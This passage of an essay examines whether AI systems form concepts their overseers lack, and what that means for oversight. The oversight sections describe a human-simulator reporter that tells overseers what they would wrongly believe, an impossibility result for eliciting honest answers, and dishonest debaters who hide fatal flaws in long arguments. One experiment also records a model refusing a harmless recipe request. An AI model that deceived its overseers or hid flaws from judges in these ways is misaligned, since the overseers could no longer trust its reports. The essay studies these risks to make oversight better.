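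People have checked proofs without understanding them. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Lance Fortnow recalls that as a graduate student in 1985 he worked through a manuscript by Johan Håstad until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, Fortnow "had nothing". He really understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it. If the same happens to readers of the AI proofs, some concepts may become clear only in later, simpler versions, much as the concept of energy quanta became clear only after Planck's derivation.

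It is easier to show that an AI system has overturned a belief than that it has formed a new concept. Multiplying two n-digit numbers was widely thought to take at least about n log n steps, and OpenAI's model found a method that takes slightly fewer. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) found the proposed bound plausible and praised the model's "brilliant ideas", although he had not checked most of the details. The result shows that an AI system's search is not limited to what experts believe. But n, log n and a count of steps are old concepts, so the result itself changes a belief and does not introduce a new concept.

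### Choosing which ideas to keep

In September 2026, a month before OpenAI's release, 25 winners of the Fields Medal accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI could now solve major problems. They argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. One of them, Terence Tao, had already spoken about this at a congress in July. According to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), he thinks the field needs to start asking philosophical questions about its goals and values. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) objects to asking only what will happen to mathematics, because this treats mathematicians as spectators. He argues that they should decide what they want to happen.

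These arguments are partly about what mathematicians should value, but they also bear on which concepts a system forms. A famous problem gives a system a clear target, but that target alone doesn't favor definitions that would help elsewhere. The bizarre code may be an example. A developer could change the target, perhaps by rewarding definitions that shorten many different proofs, as DreamCoder does with programs. People could still disagree about which problems matter, and therefore about which concepts are worth learning.

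Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, prefers to work without AI for a reason that fits the restructuring view. The Next Web attributes to him a statement on the University of Edinburgh website that mathematical ideas, "like children, must be nurtured and grow over the years". His description of how he works doesn't settle whether a system that works differently could arrive at the same ideas.

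### Does a new concept need new weights?

AlphaZero's concepts formed because training changed its weights. A language model usually works with fixed weights, and only the text it can read grows, so everything it learns during a long project has to be in that text. A fresh copy that reads the same text is in the same position as the original. If such a model forms a new concept, doing so doesn't require a lasting change to its representations.

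Optimists argue that a model that can take one small original step can take a thousand. Sceptics reply that insights don't accumulate this way. Suppose a new concept depends on four choices, with 1,000 options for each. If the model can check each choice as it makes it, it needs at most 4,000 attempts. If it can only check all four together, it may need up to a trillion (1,000⁴). Notes are little help in the second case because there is no partial success to record. A model with fixed weights also processes its thousandth page of notes in the same way as its first, whereas someone who has worked with density for a year no longer has to think about the definition.

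The best reply is that a model can learn to create partial successes. Suppose its developers train it on difficult theorems, using an automatic checker to reward correct proofs. It fails at most of them until it starts trying simpler cases and related questions, and some of what it finds is new. A sceptic can answer that abilities do not appear just because they would be useful, since animals have not evolved telepathy even though it would be useful to them.

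In mathematics, the proofs of 2026 have largely answered this objection. PSI's system found the lemmas it needed within three days, and PSI describes the run as using instances of an existing model. So a model with fixed weights can produce useful intermediate ideas through written reasoning, at least if its earlier training taught it how to look for them. The price and the new code would show that the same is true of definitions, provided that OpenAI did not train its model further while it worked on those problems. The outcome is less clear in a field such as biology, where no program can confirm within seconds that an intermediate idea is right.

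A model could also keep changing its weights after its main training, which researchers call continual learning. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT trained a language model to write its own study notes on a passage and then train on them. With the passages hidden, it answered 47 per cent of questions about them correctly, compared with 33.5 per cent when it had trained on the passages alone. The model learned facts rather than new concepts, and learning new passages made it forget some of what it had learned from earlier ones.

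AlphaZero had the advantages of both methods. Its search found good moves in explicit steps, training taught the network to suggest such moves immediately, and the next search began from those suggestions. A mathematical system could train on its own lemmas in the same way. It is an open question whether such a system would find concepts that notes alone could not reach, because the AI proofs do not include a comparison of this training with notes alone.

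### Models that know only old texts

One way to make the comparison is to train models only on texts written before a discovery. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested testing whether a model trained only on physics up to about 1900 could come up with relativity. Planck's problem might be a better first test, because historians have already separated the formula from the concept.

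The experimenter would train a model on texts from before October 1900 and give it the infrared measurements that contradicted the accepted radiation law. If the model found Planck's formula, it would have a new answer, but to show that it had the concept of energy quanta, it would also have to recognise that a resonator's energy comes in steps and apply this idea to another problem. A good test problem would be why cold solids take up less heat per degree than classical physics predicts, which Einstein explained with quanta in 1907. One copy of the model could keep its weights fixed and take unlimited notes, while another could also train on its notes.

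The experimenter could easily give the answer away through a modern footnote in a scanned book or a question such as "Could energy come in units?" There is also much less text from before 1900 than a modern model normally trains on, so a failure might only mean that the model was weak. To check this, the experimenter could train a similar model on texts up to the middle of 1906, by which time Einstein and Ehrenfest had recognised that energy must be discontinuous. If that model could not use quanta to explain the behaviour of cold solids, the first model's failure would be little evidence that the concept is hard to form.

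## Overseeing AI systems whose concepts people lack

People can rely on OpenAI's theorem about matrix multiplication without understanding the "price" in its proof, as long as they understand the statement that Lean checked and the definitions it uses. In mathematics, then, a rule check protects people from false conclusions even if the reasoning uses concepts they lack, but most of what an overseer wants to know about an AI system is not a theorem.

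### Why a rule check cannot show that a plan is safe

Suppose an AI system runs the locks, cameras and alarms of a building in order to protect a diamond. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), call this building the SmartVault. The system proposes a long sequence of actions and supports it with an argument:

> If the camera is working, it shows what is in the room.
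> The camera is working, and it shows the diamond.
> So the diamond is in the room.

A clerk could check each step of an argument that relies on a camera's image and approve it. But if a thief has fixed a photograph in front of the lens, the argument has a false premise, and checking its logic won't reveal the error. Mathematicians start from a few axioms that everyone can inspect, whereas a proof about a building would need premises about wires, glass and thieves, any of which might be wrong.

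The conclusion is also hard to define exactly. "The camera will show a diamond at noon" is easy to define, but the photograph satisfies it, and the owner wants the diamond itself to be there. To prove that a plan will leave the diamond there, somebody has to define "the diamond is there" in the terms the AI system uses to predict the plan's effects. If people don't understand those terms, they can't tell whether the definition is right, so they don't know what the proof has established.

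### Translating or imitating

The SmartVault system includes a predictor, which takes recent camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People watch the predicted video and choose plans that look good, but some of those plans might swap the diamond for a fake. The predictor must represent the swap somewhere, or it could not predict the later footage accurately. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train another part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

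The developers can train the reporter only on cases that people understand, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One is a direct translator, which restates the predictor's information in human terms. The other is a human simulator, which works out what a person who watched the video would conclude.

| What the plan does | Predicted video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
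|---|---|---|---|
| Locks the door in time | Diamond | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| Lets a robber carry it off in plain view | Empty pedestal | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| Swaps it for a perfect fake | Diamond | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

The training data cannot include correct answers for the last row, because nobody could supply them. If people also make mistakes in the easier cases, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces those mistakes.

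How hard it is to build a direct translator depends on the ontology mismatch, which is how much the system's internal categories differ from people's. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes mapping between the two sets of categories as the core difficulty. In an easy case, a person thinks of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad, while the predictor stores what is at each point in space. The translator can search these points for the diamond and report which of the three places it is in.

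After a conceptual change, an AI system's new concepts may have no equivalents among its overseer's. Suppose a system distinguishes heat from temperature, and one of the Florentine experimenters asks it whether a pot of melting ice is gaining "degree of heat". "Yes" and "no" would both mislead him. But the system could still tell him honestly when the ice will be gone and what the thermometer will read. Christiano and colleagues point out that questions about tampering are similarly straightforward, since everyone understands what it means for a camera not to show what is in the room. So an overseer who lacks the system's concepts can still ask about many of the things that matter.

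The remaining danger is a harm that the overseer would not think to ask about. Steam from boiling water burns skin much more severely than the water does, even though both are the same temperature, because steam releases a great deal of extra heat when it condenses. An overseer who thought only about temperature might ask a system how hot the steam was, get a true answer, and be satisfied with it.

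### Attempts to train an honest reporter

The Alignment Research Center invited proposals for ruling out the human simulator. Its *ELK prize results* describes one idea, which was to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, since a human simulator seems not to need that state. The reply was that a reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible after watching the video. Its answers would then change with the internal state but still only reflect what a person might believe.

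Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that the difficulty is general. If evaluators make mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will end up giving the answers the evaluators would approve. Even if they make no mistakes in training, feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest system if they would be wrong in some later situation. For example, an engineer might label thousands of programs as correct or faulty without error. A system that has learned to report whether code is correct and one that has learned to report whether the engineer would call it correct will then give the same answers until they meet a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

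The theorem means that no guarantee of honesty is possible, but it doesn't show that dishonest systems are likely. It also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the system or otherwise favour one capable system over another. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so their result holds even without an ontology mismatch. They leave open what an honest answer would be to a question about something with no counterpart in the system's model of the world.

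*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a condition under which translation would work. Suppose that a human category is always the same weighted sum of quantities inside the system:

> risk = a × first quantity + b × second quantity

Suppose risk is a weighted sum of two quantities, with weights a and b. If people understand one case with quantities (1, 0) and a risk of 2, and another with quantities (0, 1) and a risk of 3, then a is 2 and b is 3. They can then calculate that a case with quantities (4, 5) has a risk of 23, even if nobody understands that case. If the second quantity is 0 in every case that people understand, b remains unknown. The understood cases therefore need enough variety to determine both weights, but they need not include the hard cases. This method assumes that a fixed weighted sum exists, and one may not exist. For example,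 no fixed weighted sum of heat and temperature reproduces a concept that sometimes behaves like heat and sometimes like temperature.

Another proposal, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), is to vary the quality of oversight during training, tell the model the quality of the oversight each time, and then ask for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. But no ideal evaluator takes part in the training, so the model has to extrapolate, and more than one extrapolation fits the training data.

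If the restructuring view is right, overseers can use a reporter only for questions they can already state. The overseers would do best to ask about a wide range of concrete consequences and to recruit people with different expertise, in the hope that someone asks about burns. If the view is wrong, overseers could also learn the reporter's categories one definition at a time, and their questions would improve as they learned.

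### Settling an argument by checking one step

People could not read an argument of a million steps even if they understood every concept in it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems debate the answer and narrow their disagreement until a person can settle it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program, where one system writes the code and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value. The coding system traces through the function, and the reviewer objects to a single step, a call to a shared library. The coding system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the documentation is for a different version. A person can look up which version is in use without reading the rest of the code. If each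 round halves the disputed part, 20 rounds reduce a million steps to one.

This suits the stepwise view, because the whole argument rests on one local check. It works only if the honest debater can find the faulty step. When Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported on debates between people about physics problems in 2020, they had found that a dishonest debater can often produce an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues:

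> RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
> It has no prime factor larger than X, other than possibly itself.
> So it is prime.

Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so at least one of the first two lines must be false. The honest debater can't say which without knowing something about where the factors are. The dishonest debater can split each line into narrower ranges, and then split those. The honest debater can only reply that each line has a small chance of being wrong, but a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long argument that is sound. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is false, a judge who checks ten at random will miss it 99 per cent of the time.

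Factoring is an artificial case, but Barnes and Christiano give a recipe that works for ordinary questions. The debater chooses a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues for that claim and chooses another. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten of these claims are all true is only about 1 in 1,000, yet the debater need not know which ones are false.

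Barnes and Christiano also trace the problem to differences in concepts. An expert may reach an answer with a short argument that uses concepts they trust from long experience. To convince a layperson, the expert has to argue without those concepts, which makes the argument much longer, as Boolos's inference is without his two definitions. The expert may then be unable to find a mistake in the long version. So requiring every step to use only the judge's concepts can make it harder for the honest side to spot errors.

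### Putting probabilities on the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, assigns each one a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and labels its probability too high or too low, and the next round is about that subclaim. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim. The prover's reward increases with the size of the estimator's error, but only if the prover chose the right direction.

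Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true and still hold that they are not all true. That estimate is right on average whichever subclaim the prover picks, so the prover gains nothing by hiding the flaw.

The main theorem compares what an honest prover can earn with what any prover can earn. Here d is the depth to which the argument divides, ρ measures how sensitive a claim is to errors in its subclaims, and η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by doing more computation:

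> honest prover's average payoff ≥ 1 ÷ ρ^(d + 1)
> any prover's average payoff ≤ share of questions answered correctly ÷ ρ^(d + 1) + η

With ρ = 2 and d = 3, an honest prover can earn at least 0.0625, while one that answers only 60 per cent of questions correctly can earn at most 0.0375 plus the margin. Training that rewards the prover therefore favours correct answers. The first bound assumes that the prover can correctly answer every question that might come up, apart from a small share of cases. The second assumes an estimator good enough to exploit the prover's errors. The estimator's computing needs grow in proportion to the prover's and exponentially with the number of subclaims per step, by a factor of 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, ignoring some smaller factors. Each step therefore has to divide into only a few subclaims.

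The honest prover's guarantee also requires stability. An argument is stable with a given ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. (The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an earlier form of this definition, which had led to an error in the original theorem.) Suppose that 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most of them do. Reversing two of the eight at random removes the majority. Each of the eight then has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong, and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. A claim that needs all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10, because a single error changes the conclusion.

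Stability is therefore a reasonable requirement for a claim that rests on a lot of overlapping evidence. It is less suitable for a long proof in which every line is essential, though a proof checker can verify such a proof if someone writes it formally. Without stability, a correct argument may lose, but an estimator can still defeat a false one, so the protocol errs toward rejecting claims it can't confirm.

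### When the judge lacks the concept in the disputed step

The theorem takes the person's judgement as the truth about the final claim. Imagine one of the Florentines as the judge in a debate about melting ice, which ends with this line:

> Heat is entering the pot, but its temperature is not rising.

The judge hears a contradiction and rules against it, so the honest prover loses. The theorem doesn't prevent this, because it defines a "correct" answer as one that agrees with judgements like his. A judge who knows he doesn't understand the line could decline to rule, but the protocol requires a ruling.

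The honest prover could steer the debate towards results instead. It might claim that people who calculate with heat and temperature separately have predicted the melting time to within a minute in 95 trials out of 100. The Florentine can check that with a clock. The claim is also stable, since two or three badly run trials would not change the verdict on the method. Smith's pupils came to trust dots per box in a similar way, by seeing that it predicted what floats. However, a track record covers only outcomes that people can check. It provides little evidence about a kind of plan nobody has tried, and none about tampering nobody can detect.

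On the restructuring view, debate works only if the judges already have the relevant concepts or the dispute can be settled by track records. A defender of the stepwise view would expect that the prover could reach the disputed line through definitions the judge can follow. Even then, the explanation must be short enough for the debaters to find mistakes in it, and a judge who has just learned the concept may apply it badly.

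### New words for what a model has learned

Overseers could try to learn the concepts themselves. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that this will take new words. Their example is the 37th move of the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move astonished experts, and it may have come from a general pattern that people still have no name for. Using an existing word can also be worse than having no word, because people may assume it keeps its usual meaning. For example, researchers found a single unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". People are likely to assume that this unit does what they mean by sentiment, and they would be more likely to check if it had a new name.

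A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. Hewitt and his co-authors add a new word to the vocabulary and adjust only its numbers until requests containing the word produce the right kind of answer. Nothing else in the model changes, so the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

In one test, researchers tried to capture what Gemma, a small Google model, counts as a good answer. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained a new word on the best and worst of them. When the word was used to ask for "extremely" good answers, they scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good answers. The difference is small, partly because Gemma gives most answers a 4. But the word did capture something about the model's standards, since asking for the opposite of "good" produced a refusal to give a recipe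 for tiramisu, and refusals were often the answers that Gemma scored lowest.

Larger experiments followed in Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They trained words for seven kinds of answer, then asked the model what each word meant. To test its explanations, they put them into requests in place of the word. The table gives the share of the gap that each closed between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples. (A figure above 100 means that the answers went further than the examples.)

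| Kind of answer | New word | Model's long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The model could usually explain a word well enough to get the same behaviour from itself, but a person might not understand the explanation. In an earlier informal trial, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant one-sentence answers. Asking it for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is 65 per cent of the way to the average length of the examples. The effect was even stronger in a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, because people see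 no connection between the word and brevity.

Anyone can now use "lack" to get short answers, but for them the word is a placeholder. They have a rule for using it but no meaning that would explain the rule. People can easily see afterwards what "lack" does because they already have the concept of brevity. This would be much harder with a concept they don't have. The closest case in these experiments is a word for answers to which a stronger model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time with the new word, compared with 28 per cent when it saw five examples. People have no everyday word for this property, but again the model learned it rather than people.

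The experiments therefore show that new words give people more control over a model, but not whether people can learn what the words mean. Researchers could test this by giving people examples of a model's concept, with and without the new word and the model's description, and asking them to predict which new answers will fit the concept. The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves did something similar without the words, but they were among the best chess players in the world. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim say that a new word helps only if the concept is just beyond the learner's understanding.

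### Whether people could keep up

PSI's system found its proof in three days, while children need years to understand counting. To keep up with a system that formed new concepts every week, overseers would have to learn much faster than children do. That may be possible, because learning a concept from someone who has it can be much quicker than discovering it. Kepler's readers, for example, could replace "soul" with "force" as soon as he told them to. But good teaching often fails to change pupils' concepts, and no study has measured how long adult experts take to learn a concept that an AI system formed.

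Overseers could also specialise. If 100 people each learned two new concepts in a year, with no overlap, together they would cover 200 concepts. But a single step may use two of the concepts together, and only 100 of the 19,900 possible pairs would be fully understood by any one person. For the other pairs, two specialists would have to judge the step jointly, each understanding one of the concepts. Experiments on dividing up reasoning have not yet tested whether people can do that.

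If concepts change in groups, as the restructuring view holds, overseers would need to learn whole groups at a time. Developers might have to teach the overseers long before using a system for anything important, and hold back systems whose concepts nobody had yet learned. If concepts can arrive one by one, a definition and some well-chosen examples might be enough to teach each one, and the limit would be reading time. In both cases, the overseers depend on the system, or on people who have studied it, to teach them honestly. They could check what they had learned by predicting new cases, though this check would have the same blind spot as any other track record.

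### Do different learners arrive at the same concepts?

This would matter less if capable learners tended to form the same concepts, as Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under their Platonic representation hypothesis, neural networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks improve, because they all model the same world. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to people. If brains share this representation, whatever makes models better should also make their internal activity more like brain activity.

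Hewitt and colleagues expect the opposite once systems surpass people. A model may well come to think more like a person as it learns to write as well as one, but it must have something people lack if it can do what no person can. Both expectations could be right at different stages, so evidence from models below human level would be of little use for predicting how models above it think.

The evidence also depends on how researchers measure similarity. One way is to show the same items to two networks and count how many of each item's nearest neighbours are the same in both. If one network places a steel bolt closest to a nail and a lead weight, and another places it closest to a nail and a cork, they share one neighbour out of two. Other measures compare the pattern of similarities among all the items.

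Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that large networks can appear similar by chance. Wider networks score higher on measures of overall similarity even if they have nothing in common, and deeper ones offer more pairs of layers from which researchers can report the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the items to remove any real match and counted only similarity above the level that remained. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, tested on 1,024 captioned images, the correction lowered the correlation between overall similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. When they instead measured similarity by shared neighbours, meaning whether both models place the same items close together, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that as models improve, they converge on which items are close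 together but not on how close those items are.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) replied that the agreement is not just local. It linked all the items into one network with the smallest possible total link length, and found that better models share more of these links. Agreement on the lengths was again much weaker. A month later, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) arranged the measures of agreement by how strict they are. Huh and colleagues' claim is about agreement on the strictest measures, but their evidence comes from shared neighbours, one of the least strict.

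Models may also use similar representations differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 language models. The similarity of the models' representations (1 means identical) averaged 0.875 in the layers before a model's answer formed and 0.274 in the layers after. Models were also more alike on problems most got wrong (0.897) than on those most got right (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones, perhaps because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic. These figures come from an overall measure of the kind that Gröger and colleagues found unreliable, and untrained networks scored higher on it (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). The high scores are therefore weak evidence of shared concepts. The drop after the answer forms is harder to attribute to the measure's flaws, though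 the models were small by current standards.

Two people can agree about which objects are similar and still have different concepts. Asked to compare household objects by heaviness, a child and an adult might agree almost perfectly. Both would put a steel bolt near a lead weight and far from a feather. But the child means felt heaviness and the adult means weight, so they disagree about whether a crumb of Styrofoam weighs anything. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the general point that similar internal structure does not establish that two models represent the same thing. An overseer who relied on that similarity would be misled in the unusual cases where oversight matters most.

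On the stepwise view, shared neighbours could still be useful because they provide common examples from which a system can start explaining an unfamiliar concept, and most of a person's concepts would need no translation. On the restructuring view, two systems can agree about nearly everything and still differ in a small group of connected concepts, so overseers would need evidence about that group. Even then, convergence between AI systems would save some work. Gemini reacted to "lack", which Gemma came up with, so people who had spent a year learning one model's concept might not have to start again with the next model.
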